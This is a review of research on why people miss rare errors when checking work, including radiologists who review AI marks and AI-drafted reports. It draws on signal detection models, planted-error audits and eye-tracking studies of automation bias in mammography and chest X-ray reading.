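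If the radiologists had changed only their decision criterion in the clinic, their false alarms should have fallen further. Their d′ was about 1.8 in the laboratory and about 1.4 in the clinic. Readers with a d′ of 1.8 who miss 30% of cancers would call only about 10% of normal cases abnormal, rather than the 20% seen in the clinic. The radiologists may also have searched less thoroughly there, though fifty normal cases are too few to settle the point. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* offers some support from baggage screening, reporting that when threats are rare, people look at fewer objects in each bag and decide sooner that it is safe.

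### How discrimination can stay flat while misses rise

An earlier result seemed to contradict this. In 2003, David Gur and colleagues had readers interpret images in a laboratory at different prevalences and found no change in the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. To draw this curve, researchers ask readers how confident they are that each image is abnormal, then plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every cut-off on the confidence scale. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal image gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal one.

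Suppose a reader becomes more reluctant to report disease when it is rare and lowers every rating by 20 points. The images stay in the same order, so the area under the ROC curve does not change. But if the reader recalls every patient rated above 50, fewer patients are now recalled, and some of those left out have cancer. The area measures how well a reader can rank images, while a patient's recall depends on where the reader sets the threshold. In *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007) reanalyzed the ratings from 2003 and found that they changed with prevalence. Evans and colleagues point out that this change is consistent with a shift in the threshold.

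In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues had 22 radiologists read the same 30 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal, and varied only the number of abnormal images they told the radiologists to expect. Viewing times changed, but the area under the curve, a measure of accuracy, did not. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, which combines this experiment with a similar one by the same group, reports that radiologists spent 8 to 10 seconds on a normal image when they expected 9 abnormal images out of 30, and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected 22. Fifteen abnormal images might be too few to reveal a modest loss of accuracy from halving the viewing time.

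The signal detection model gives an idea of how far the criterion can move while d′ stays the same. Put the average normal image at 0 on its scale of evidence, so that the average abnormal image is at d′. An observer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should call an image abnormal when its evidence exceeds

cut-off = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′,

where p is the prevalence. An image exactly at the cut-off is as likely to be abnormal as normal.

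With a d′ of 2 and a prevalence of 50%, the logarithm is zero and the cut-off is 1, which is one standard deviation below the average abnormal image, so the observer misses 16% of the targets. At a prevalence of 2%, the logarithm of 49 is 3.9 and the cut-off rises to 2.95, well above the average abnormal image, so the observer misses about 83%.

| Prevalence | Targets missed | Normal images called abnormal | Mistakes per 1,000 images | Mistakes if the observer calls everything normal |
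|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% | 159 | 500 |
| 10% | 54% | 1.8% | 70 | 100 |
| 2% | 83% | 0.2% | 18 | 20 |

When only 2% of cases contain a target, the most accurate strategy is only slightly more accurate than answering "no target" every time. In 1,000 cases, it catches 3 of the 20 targets. An observer who kept the cut-off they used when targets were more common would catch 17, but would also raise about 155 false alarms.

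People usually shift less than the model predicts. Wolfe's observers missed 30% of targets at 1% prevalence, while the model predicts 90% for a d′ of 2. Their task was easier than a d′ of 2 implies, since they missed only 7% when targets were common, but even for a d′ of 3 the model predicts that they would miss a little over half. Rarity generally increases misses less when targets are easy to find. This may explain why the radiologists and novices in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, who made few errors of any kind, did not miss more lesions when lesions were rare.

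The model also weights a missed cancer and a needless recall equally. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, (1 − p)/p becomes (1 − p)/(kp). At 2% prevalence, the best observer misses 42% of targets when k is 10, and 16% again when k is 49. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards also helped people detect rare targets, but prevalence had the stronger effect when the two conflicted.

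### A better AI gives its checker less to find

Suppose one version of a drafting model makes a serious error in 10% of its drafts, and the next version in 2%. A radiologist checks 1,000 drafts from each, with a d′ of 2 for telling faulty drafts from sound ones, and treats missing a faulty draft as no worse or better than rejecting a sound one. The first version produces 100 faulty drafts, of which the radiologist approves 54. The second produces 20, of which the radiologist approves 17. Patients are better off with the second version, but the number of faulty drafts falls fivefold while the number approved falls only about threefold, because the radiologist's catch rate drops from 46% to 17%.

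*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reaches a starker result with a model of how long a person should spend checking. In the model, a more accurate AI saves time but doesn't improve the quality of the finished work, until errors become so rare that checking is no longer worthwhile. The longer a person looks, the more likely they are to find an error if there is one, but each extra minute adds less. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, and wastes ten hours if it gets through. The checker should then spend about 12 minutes on a draft from an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, and about 4 minutes if it is wrong 2% of the time. In both cases, 0.85% of the drafts go out with an error.

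This is a prediction about a worker who calculates ideally, and Lijo tested parts of it only on an AI reviewer. Reed's radiologists halved their viewing time when they expected fewer abnormal images, which is at least a change in the predicted direction.

Most of this evidence comes from search tasks, and a radiologist looking for findings the draft left out is also searching. Checking a sentence already in the draft is more like comparing a traveller's face with the photograph on an identity card. In *You shall not pass*, people missed a larger share of mismatches when mismatches were rare. Their criterion for calling a mismatch had shifted, while their ability to tell matches from mismatches changed much less.

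### How people learn that errors are rare

In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 25 people without training and 21 experts, mostly medical technologists, to identify blasts, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. Nobody told them how common blasts would be. At first, half the pictures showed blasts, and later a fifth did. When people saw after each answer whether it was right, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell a blast once blasts were rarer. The experts shifted less than the novices, and d′, a measure of how well people can tell blasts from other cells, did not change with prevalence in either group. Without feedback, neither group shifted significantly.

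In some other experiments without feedback, rarity has even had the opposite effect. As blue dots became rarer among purple ones, people started calling purplish dots blue.

Radiologists who approve drafts are probably subject to the prevalence effect even though they seldom hear afterwards whether each draft was right. People show the effect without feedback if they know the base rate, and a radiologist who has seen the vendor's accuracy figures knows it roughly. Experience may also produce the effect. The experts who began Lyu's experiment without feedback were already reluctant to say "blast", perhaps because they rarely see one at work.

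Researchers are less sure what happens in the mind when the criterion shifts. *Prevalence induced Biases in Medical Image Decision-making* (Trueblood, 2021) questions the usual conclusion that prevalence does not alter how people perceive an image. Trueblood's group modelled each decision as evidence that builds up until it reaches one of two thresholds, "blast" or "not blast". According to Lyu and colleagues, novices mostly started closer to "not blast" when blasts were rare, while in experts more of the bias lay in the evidence itself, which leaned towards "not blast". If that is right, asking experts to look longer may not help much, because accumulating evidence reduces the effect of a biased starting point but does not correct a bias in the evidence.

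### Majority votes can make it worse

Companies that need reliable labels for images often ask several people and take the majority answer. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) examined whether this removes the prevalence effect. They started from experiments by Trueblood's group, in which students classified white blood cells and were told before each block what share would be blasts. When the share was 10%, individual students missed 51.1% of the blasts. Majority votes of seven did no better, and appeared to do slightly worse.

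To see why, suppose that each voter independently misses a blast with probability m. A vote of three misses it when at least two of them do, which happens with probability 3m² − 2m³. If m is 30%, the vote misses 21.6%, so voting helps. If m is 51.1%, the vote misses 51.6%, and a vote of seven misses about 52.4%. Once the typical voter is more likely than not to be wrong, adding voters makes the wrong answer more certain. (Real votes are also less independent than this, because a hard image tends to fool several people at once.)

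Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where users compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. Contestants got no feedback on two thirds of the images, 20% of which were blasts. They saw the right answer after each image in the remaining third, and only these images counted towards the prizes. Blasts made up 20% of the feedback images for some contestants and 50% for others. Within each group, some answered yes or no, while others used a slider to say how likely the cell was to be a blast.

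When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, individuals missed about 35 to 40% of the blasts in the main stream and raised false alarms on about 10 to 15% of the other cells, whichever way they answered. With balanced feedback, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together. The prizes probably explain part of this. A contestant whose score depends on accuracy benefits from saying "yes" sparingly when a fifth of the scored images are blasts, but has no reason to when half of them are. Balanced feedback also raised the share of blasts among all the images a contestant saw from 20% to 30%.

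The slider paid off when the researchers combined answers. Votes of nine people answering yes or no missed 28% of the blasts when feedback was unbalanced, and averages of nine probabilities missed far fewer. The researchers also tried to correct the probabilities afterwards with the formula

ln(f/(1 − f)) = α ln(p/(1 − p)) + β,

where p is the stated probability and f the corrected one. Changing β moves all the answers up or down, and changing α spreads them out or squeezes them together. The images with known answers show which values of α and β fit best.

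Correcting each person's answers separately backfired, raising individuals' misses to 58% while lowering false alarms to about 3%. The researchers counted any answer under 50% as a "no", and when blasts are rare, an accurate probability for a doubtful cell will often be under 50%. Averages of nine corrected answers were still too low. In the example Epping and colleagues plot, about three quarters of the cells with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts. That makes sense if the nine people had partly different reasons for suspicion, because those reasons together are stronger than any one person's.

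A second correction, fitted to the averages, raised many of these cells above 50%. Misses fell to about 9%, and false alarms were only about 3%. Image classifiers trained on the various labels showed much the same pattern of errors as their labels, so the correction also improved the classifiers.

A hospital could borrow the idea by asking radiologists how likely each draft is to contain an error, instead of only whether they approve it, and sending the doubtful drafts to someone else. This might not work as well as it did in the experiment, where each picture showed one cell in the middle and participants answered one question about it. A radiologist who never looks behind the collarbone will give a low probability of error to a draft that omits a nodule there, and the next eight radiologists may do the same.

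### Planting errors on purpose

Feedback and recalibration both require cases with known answers. Measuring a catch rate does too, because nobody can count missed errors without knowing where they were. One way to get such cases is to plant errors in routine work.

Airports already use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The system records whether the security officer spots it and gives immediate feedback. At many airports, EU rules require officers whose hit rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At the European airport in that study, officers detected 88% of the projected threats.

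That figure measures how well officers find projected threats, and real ones may be harder to find. Fifty-one officers rated a sample of 600 projected images for the same study. After a correction for the extra misses in the sample, 34% of the images had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. An officer who learns to spot the flaws will score well without getting better at finding weapons. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. These rates come from another study and can't be compared directly with the 88%, but they are a reason to treat high scores on projected threats with caution.

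Planted errors in AI drafts have the same weakness. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in scientific papers, acknowledges that its errors may not resemble real ones and that nobody knows how common each kind of real error is. It considers adjusting for the share of errors that reviewers catch. If they catch only 10% of some type, the total would be estimated at ten times the number they find. This fails for any type that reviewers never catch, because the estimate would be zero however many exist. A hospital could instead plant real AI errors found in careful audits, though these would not include any the auditors had missed.

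Planting errors might also raise the catch rate by making errors less rare. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in the laboratory, and only bursts of trials with many targets and feedback helped people find rare targets. These bursts also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* inserted fake targets into a simulated screening task, and people again detected more targets. But in one of its experiments, false alarms rose almost threefold, to about 20%, and people got no better at telling targets from non-targets. The researchers judged the increase in false alarms unacceptable for real screening.

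The best recent results come from *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), in which the researchers scattered planted targets among ordinary trials. In one experiment, students looked for a T or an O among similar letters. They found 68.7% of the real targets without planted ones and 74.4% with them, and false alarms stayed below 2%. Detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter that the researchers planted more often. For the other letter, it rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. In another experiment, the researchers planted only one of the two letters, and detection of the other did not improve.

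Eye tracking suggested that this happened because, with planted targets, people looked first at the letters that resembled the one planted most often. They did not look at more letters before giving up. By the same logic, a hospital that plants drafts with missing nodules may make its radiologists better at finding nodules but not fractures. To avoid this, it would have to plant many kinds of error, each fairly often.

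Planting errors takes time. Becker and colleagues added 50 planted trials to every 150 real ones in their experiments, which meant a third more work for a gain of about six percentage points. Hospitals would also need safeguards to keep planted errors out of patients' records. Evans and colleagues had to create false identities and histories for their test mammograms and block the mammograms from official reporting, though they suggest the method could become a routine audit.

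### How many planted errors a measurement needs

If a checker's true catch rate is c and the hospital plants n errors, the measured rate will fall within about 1.96 × √(c(1 − c)/n) of c in 95% of such tests. For a catch rate near 50%, a margin of 10 percentage points requires 97 planted errors, and a margin of 5 points requires 385. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80% after a change in procedure, the hospital would have to plant about 290 errors before the change and another 290 after it. A checker who catches all of 30 planted errors might still miss nearly 10% in the long run.

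Waiting for natural errors would take longer. If 2% of drafts are faulty, you would need about 4,850 drafts to get 97 faulty ones, and someone would have to check every draft carefully to find them.

With one planted error in every 100 drafts, a radiologist who approves 50 drafts a day would need about 190 working days to see 97 planted errors. Planting one in every ten drafts would cut that to about 20 days, but it would also raise the share of faulty drafts from 2% to about 12%. In the model above, a radiologist with a d′ of 2 catches 17% of errors when 2% of drafts are faulty and about 50% when about 12% are. The faster test would therefore produce a catch rate roughly three times as high as the one in ordinary work.

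## What happens to a radiologist's reading when the AI's marks are wrong?

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks each spot on a mammogram that might be cancer, and the radiologist decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammograms in 1998, long before software could write reports. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, Medicare was paying for CAD by 2002, and by 2008 American radiologists were using it on 74% of mammograms.

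### CAD raised recalls more reliably than accuracy

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) tested 19 radiologists on 120 mammograms, with and without CAD. Thirty-one of the women had cancers that were found only after a screening reader had judged the mammogram negative, so these were hard cases. With CAD, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, but the share of women without cancer whom they recalled also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%. Both pairs of rates give a signal detection d′ of about 0.5, which means the radiologists had become more willing to recall women but no better at telling which ones had cancer.

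The software made an average of 2.8 marks per case and marked something in 82% of the women without cancer. At that rate, 1,000 women in ordinary screening would get about 2,800 marks, and about three of the women would have cancer. A radiologist using such a system probably learns quickly that a mark is weak evidence of cancer.

Larger studies of everyday practice were no more encouraging. The same review describes a study by Joshua Fenton and colleagues of community mammography facilities between 1998 and 2002, which found that radiologists' overall accuracy was lower with CAD. A 2011 study found more recalls with CAD and no gain in sensitivity, and Constance Lehman and colleagues again found no benefit in 2015. These studies were observational, so the facilities that used CAD may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not fully correct for. But a benefit as large as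 CAD's buyers hoped for would have been hard to miss across so many mammograms.

Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, still expected CAD to become more important once its designers had dealt with some neglected problems. One is that average sensitivity can hide harm. If a radiologist finds one cancer because CAD marked it and misses another because CAD didn't, their sensitivity stays the same.

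*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined cancers that the software left unmarked. Twenty film readers used CAD on 60 sets of mammograms, half of them with cancer. The researchers chose the 60 sets so that the software was wrong about half of the cancers. The readers did unexpectedly badly, so the researchers gave the same mammograms to 19 other readers without CAD. According to *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), when the software had failed to flag a cancer, readers with CAD recognised it 21% of the time and readers without CAD 46% of the time.

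This looks like automation bias, where people go along with what a machine flags or fails to flag, even though they would have decided differently alone. But the two groups were different people, and the second may simply have been better readers. Later studies avoided that problem by testing the same radiologists more than once.

### When the AI gives a wrong answer

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a category that they believed came from a new AI system. It was right for all of the first 10 mammograms, which gave them a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the average experience in each group, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from 2026, gives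 the results:

| Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table somewhat overstates the harm of wrong suggestions because it compares them with right ones, which presumably helped some radiologists reach answers they would not have reached alone. With no suggestion, the radiologists might have scored somewhere in between. Still, even the most experienced group answered incorrectly more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

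A similar experiment from 2026 found a smaller effect. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan moved 30% of an AI's categories up or down by one step without telling the six radiologists using it. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologists followed the altered category in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before judging the mammogram themselves. When they judged the mammogram first, they still changed to the wrong answer in 33.9%. Judging first therefore gave them little protection, at least against an answer only one step off.

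Bernstein and colleagues had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decide whether each patient needed a CT. Half of the X-rays showed a lung cancer. The radiologists had no AI the first time. After that, a supposed AI answer of "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of each image, and the experimenter also read it aloud. The researchers had made up these answers, 12 of which were deliberately wrong.

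The fake AI called four cancers normal. Radiologists missed these cancers in an estimated 2.7% of readings without AI and in 20.7% to 33.0% with it, depending on how the researchers presented the AI. The analysis included only five radiologists, so each percentage rests on 20 readings. The direction of the change is still fairly convincing, because the same radiologists had already seen these images without AI and had nearly always asked for the CT.

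The lowest of the three rates came from the session in which the AI drew a box around anything it classified as abnormal. The AI drew no box on the four missed cancers, so those images looked the same as in the other sessions. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on other images, which left the radiologists more attention for these four. But practice might also explain the lower rate, because the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading every image for the fourth time.

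### When the AI marks nothing

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested experienced readers with a commercial product. Ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with software from the company Lunit, which marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers had picked the cases so that the AI was often wrong:

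| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 26 marked correctly | 14 missed |
| No cancer | 6 left unmarked | 14 marked falsely |

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The typical reader found 10 of these cancers without AI and five or six with it. On the 14 normal cases with false marks, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, or from three women correctly cleared without AI to five or six with it.

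Both changes could have happened because the readers were less inclined to recall patients in the second round, regardless of what the AI marked. That alone would have led them to find fewer cancers and raise fewer false alarms. The study design cannot rule this out, because every reader did the round without AI first and no group read the cases twice without AI.

The signal detection model gives a rough estimate of how much of the fall in sensitivity a general reluctance to recall women could explain. The readers' false-alarm rate on the 14 normal cases fell from 79% to 61%. Raising the decision criterion enough to cause that drop, with no other change, would have lowered their sensitivity on the 14 missed cancers from 71% to about 51%, but it actually fell to 39%. General reluctance could therefore account for about 20 of the 32 points, and the missing marks for the other 12. This split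 is uncertain because the false marks may also have made the readers more likely to recall women. If so, the underlying reluctance must have been greater than the false-alarm rate shows, and it could explain more of the fall.

The abstract gives sensitivity only for the cancers that the AI missed, so it doesn't show whether readers were relying on the marks or had become more reluctant to report cancer in general. Their results on the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly would show which. Readers who had become more reluctant would have missed more of those cancers too, while readers who were relying on the marks would have found at least as many as before.

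Other experiments suggest that the marks themselves affect which cancers readers miss. According to *The message matters*, several laboratory studies have found that people miss fewer of the cancers CAD marks, and more of those it fails to mark, than they do without CAD. Bernstein's radiologists also became more accurate when the fake AI was right. General reluctance can't explain why readers did better on some cancers and worse on others. The missing marks therefore probably did cause Taib's readers to miss some cancers, though the effect may be well under 32 points.

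### What the eye tracker recorded

One possible explanation is that readers search less when the screen shows no marks. On the cancers that the AI missed, Taib's readers made 0.44 fixations per second, compared with 0.47 when they had no AI. Their fixations also became slightly shorter, 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56, but evidently on the normal cases with false marks. The team's abstract reports the change for those cases, as does a passage from the paper quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026). In that passage, the researchers interpret the change as a more superficial look at false marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* evidently made a mistake in attributing it to the cancers that the AI missed.

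Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, writes that the eye tracking explained the mechanism and that the search itself had contracted. This claim is too strong, because over a 25-second reading, the difference between 0.47 and 0.44 fixations per second is less than one fixation. So small a difference is unlikely to explain why a reader would miss four or five more cancers out of 14. Perhaps the readers looked at most of these cancers as before but dismissed them because the AI had not marked them, which would make the misses decision errors. Sorting the misses by dwell time, or how long the reader looked at each cancer, would test this explanation.

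The eye tracking is weak evidence against general reluctance. According to the passages in Hall, the readers' fixations changed only on cases where the AI was wrong. If the second round had felt different just because it came second, their fixations should have changed on the other cases too.

### False marks do not always mislead

When the AI marked something falsely, Taib's readers raised fewer false alarms, while Bernstein's raised many more. Without AI, Bernstein's radiologists asked for an unnecessary CT in 51.4% of the eight normal cases that the fake AI would later call abnormal, and with AI they did so in 80.5 to 86.0%.

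The difference may come from what the AI showed the readers. Bernstein's fake system showed only the word "Abnormal", while the Lunit software gave each mark a score, which could be low. AuntMinnie shows a normal mammogram with three marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the 10 readers marked something on it for recall without AI, but only two did with AI. A radiologist worried about a spot may well be reassured by a score of 35%. If many of the false marks had scores this low, the AI was in effect correctly indicating that the spots were probably harmless.

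Radiologists also discount an AI's flags in real screening. In a Swedish trial with about 55,000 women, an AI and two radiologists read each mammogram. The clinic recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI, compared with 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist, according to DOTmed. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* mentions a concern from the trial that radiologists agreed too readily with some wrong flags and not often enough with right ones.

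Taib and colleagues recommend that vendors set their software to miss as few cancers as possible, because readers can dismiss false marks. They also recommend doing this without adding marks, since their readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more. But lowering a given AI's threshold produces more marks, so vendors could meet both conditions only with a better AI. Experience with CAD shows that giving radiologists too many marks can cause problems.

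### How many cancers would a missing mark cost?

The AI in Taib's test missed 14 of 40 cancers, far more than a hospital would accept. If an AI missed only 10%, it would leave 100 of every 1,000 cancers unmarked. Readers with a sensitivity of 71% on those 100 would miss 29, and readers with a sensitivity of 39% would miss 61, so the lack of marks would lead to 32 more missed cancers.

The AI can make up for this on the 900 cancers that it does mark. If a is the share of cancers the AI marks, g is the readers' gain in sensitivity on those, and h is their loss on the rest, then the overall change in sensitivity is

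a × g − (1 − a) × h.

If the AI marks 90% of cancers and readers' sensitivity on the unmarked 10% falls by 32 points, the marks must raise sensitivity on the marked cancers by 3.6 points to keep the readers' overall sensitivity the same.

The result depends heavily on where the AI's threshold is set. Imaging Technology News (2025) reports on an AI that caught 74.4% of cancers when only its highest risk category counted as positive, and 94.0% when the intermediate category counted as well. Here is the same sum for both settings:

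| Cancers the AI misses, per 1,000 | Readers miss at 71% sensitivity | Readers miss at 39% sensitivity | Gain needed on marked cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 17 | 37 | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 29 | 61 | 3.6 points |
| 256 | 74 | 156 | 11.0 points |

The more sensitive setting looks much safer, but it flagged 41.8% of all women, while the stricter one flagged 14.0%. The first row is probably also too optimistic, because cancers that an AI misses even at its most sensitive setting are likely to be faint. Readers working alone might find fewer than 71% of them.

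The break-even calculation compares only totals. The women whose cancers a radiologist finds because of a mark are different from the women whose cancers the radiologist misses but would have found without the AI.

### When a narrower search helps

AI support can realistically improve radiologists' detection of marked cancers by a few percentage points. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read the mammograms of 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without AI support. With AI, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, though either increase could be due to chance. Reading took about as long with AI as without it.

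With AI, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast, down from 11.1%, and they looked at the cancers for 5.4 seconds, up from 4.4. Their eyes did not reach the cancers any sooner. Gommers told RSNA that a low AI score probably reassured radiologists and let them move faster through clearly normal cases, while a high score made them look again.

Pesapane contrasts Taib's result with a study that *Radiology* published a week later, in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. He thinks Taib's result was so much worse because of who was reading with the AI. A simpler explanation is that the studies counted different cases. Taib's 39% covers only cancers that the AI missed, while a detection rate, like Gommers's sensitivity, covers all cancers, and most AI systems mark most of them. The later study also had no data on the cancers its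 readers missed (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026), so it could not have shown the harm that Taib found.

Looking at less of the image does no harm if the only abnormality is under a mark or there is no abnormality, but it is harmful if the patient has an abnormality that the AI did not mark, because the unmarked areas now get less attention. The radiologist can't tell from the marks which is the case, but they can know what the software was built to find. If it marks only lung nodules, for example, the radiologist has no reason to spend less time on the ribs.

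AI marks do not always narrow a radiologist's search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025) recorded three radiologists reading 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes that they believed came from an AI. When a box correctly marked a nodule, the radiologists reached it 1.3 seconds sooner, but they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image and looked at about 10 percentage points more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues describe this as finding fast and verifying thoroughly. However, the radiologists always read the images with boxes first, so they had already seen every image when they read them without boxes. That alone could have made the second reading faster and less thorough.

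The timing of the marks may matter a good deal. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites evidence that people rely too much on marks mainly when the marks are there from the start, and less when they appear after a first decision. In an experiment in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people who searched each mammogram before seeing the marks missed fewer cancers overall than those who saw the marks at once, and raised no more false alarms. However, they missed 11% of the correctly marked cancers, compared with 6% for those who saw the marks at once.

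This seems to conflict with Pesapane's experiment, in which looking first hardly helped, but the tasks were different. Showing a mark late protects against search errors because the radiologist has already searched the image. Pesapane's radiologists had to choose a category on a scale, and they could still change it towards the AI's answer however carefully they had looked.

AI marks may disrupt how trainees search an image, as well as making them miss findings. In *The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Belde, Kapaj and colleagues had six novices and six experts read 50 chest X-rays before, during and after a period with AI. They divided each image into a grid of 49 squares, recorded the order in which the reader's gaze visited them, and counted the changes needed to turn one sequence into another. Fewer changes mean the reader followed a more consistent route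 from image to image. The novices' routes became much more irregular with AI and stayed irregular after it was removed, while the experts' routes did not change significantly. An irregular route is not necessarily worse, and the abstract does not report whether the novices missed more findings.

### Chest X-rays from ordinary patients

Most of these experiments used sets of cases with far more disease than radiologists normally see. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe raised this issue with Gommers's study in an editorial and called for a test in real screening, where cancers are rare.

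A study in Munich by Lemke and colleagues came closer to everyday work by using chest X-rays from 1,200 consecutive patients. Five radiologists with one to six years' experience read the X-rays once without AI and once with each of four commercial products. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* reports that none of the products consistently made them more accurate. For nodules and for fluid around the lungs, some radiologists were less accurate with certain products than without AI, because of extra false alarms. Three of the five radiologists read faster, by a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four felt more confident.

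Some of those false alarms may have been real findings. The researchers judged the answers against the final clinical reports, and against CT where the patient had one. Clinical reports can be incomplete. If the AI marked a small nodule that the original radiologist had missed, in a patient who had no CT, the study would have counted the nodule as a false alarm. Such errors could hide some of the AI's benefit, but they don't explain why most of the radiologists became more confident, since nobody had told them whether they were right.

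### Some radiologists follow the AI much more than others

Averages also hide large differences between readers. Matsumoto's X-rays included 12 with a nodule and no box. On these, the three radiologists' average score fell modestly with the boxes, but only one of them did worse, going from 66.7% right without the boxes to 16.7% with them. The other two improved slightly, from 58.3% to 66.7% and from 41.7% to 58.3%.

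The radiologist who did so badly on unmarked nodules was following the boxes on every type of image. With the boxes, this person's accuracy rose from 82.3% to 99.0% on correctly marked nodules and from 64.6% to 97.9% on normal images without a box, but fell from 58.3% to 16.7% on normal images with a false box. This radiologist was also the fastest of the three, typically spending about five seconds on an image with the boxes, while the others spent 13 to 15. Overall sensitivity was 80.8% with the boxes and 79.2% without, so a hospital that looked only at that measure would have noticed nothing wrong.

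In 2024, Feiyang Yu and colleagues studied such differences on a larger scale, with 140 radiologists and a range of findings on chest X-rays. The effect of AI varied between radiologists and between findings, and years of experience did not reliably predict who would benefit. Alberdi's group had found something similar with CAD. The standard analysis of an earlier British trial found no net effect on detection. AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers* describes a later analysis, which found that CAD helped in some cases and harmed in others, depending on how sensitive the reader was and how difficult the case was.

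In several experiments, more experienced readers were misled less often by the AI's errors. Pesapane's least experienced readers followed a wrong category from the AI 41.7% of the time and his most experienced 30.0%, though each group had only two people. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, on scans where the AI had sometimes marked a harmless variation. The inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of those scans as unremarkable without the false mark but only 23.3% with it. The very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable with or without the mark.

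A false mark, like a false statement in a draft, gives the reader a place to check, so experience can help. A missing mark gives the reader nothing to check, which may be why the readers in Taib's study, who had a median of 14 years' experience, resisted false marks but still missed more of the cancers that the AI had missed.

Developers are trying to help by showing readers how far to trust each AI result. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes one such system for mammograms, presented at the RSNA meeting in December. With it, sensitivity was 93%, and 94.6% of the women classed as negative did not have cancer. About one in 19 therefore did, so the test must have included a far higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening does. The system could help when the AI is wrong and its uncertainty is high. A harder test would count the cancers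 readers find when the AI has missed them with high confidence.

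## What changes when the AI writes the report or gives reasons?

CAD software marks a few spots on an image, whereas a VLM writes about the whole examination. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a model used in an American health system with 12 hospitals. A server sends the model each new X-ray, the reason for the examination and an earlier X-ray for comparison. The model usually writes a draft in about three seconds, and the draft appears in the radiologist's usual reporting software. The radiologist then corrects it, much as a senior radiologist corrects a trainee's draft. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a cruder arrangement at other hospitals, where the model runs on a separate computer and radiologists paste its draft into their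 own system.

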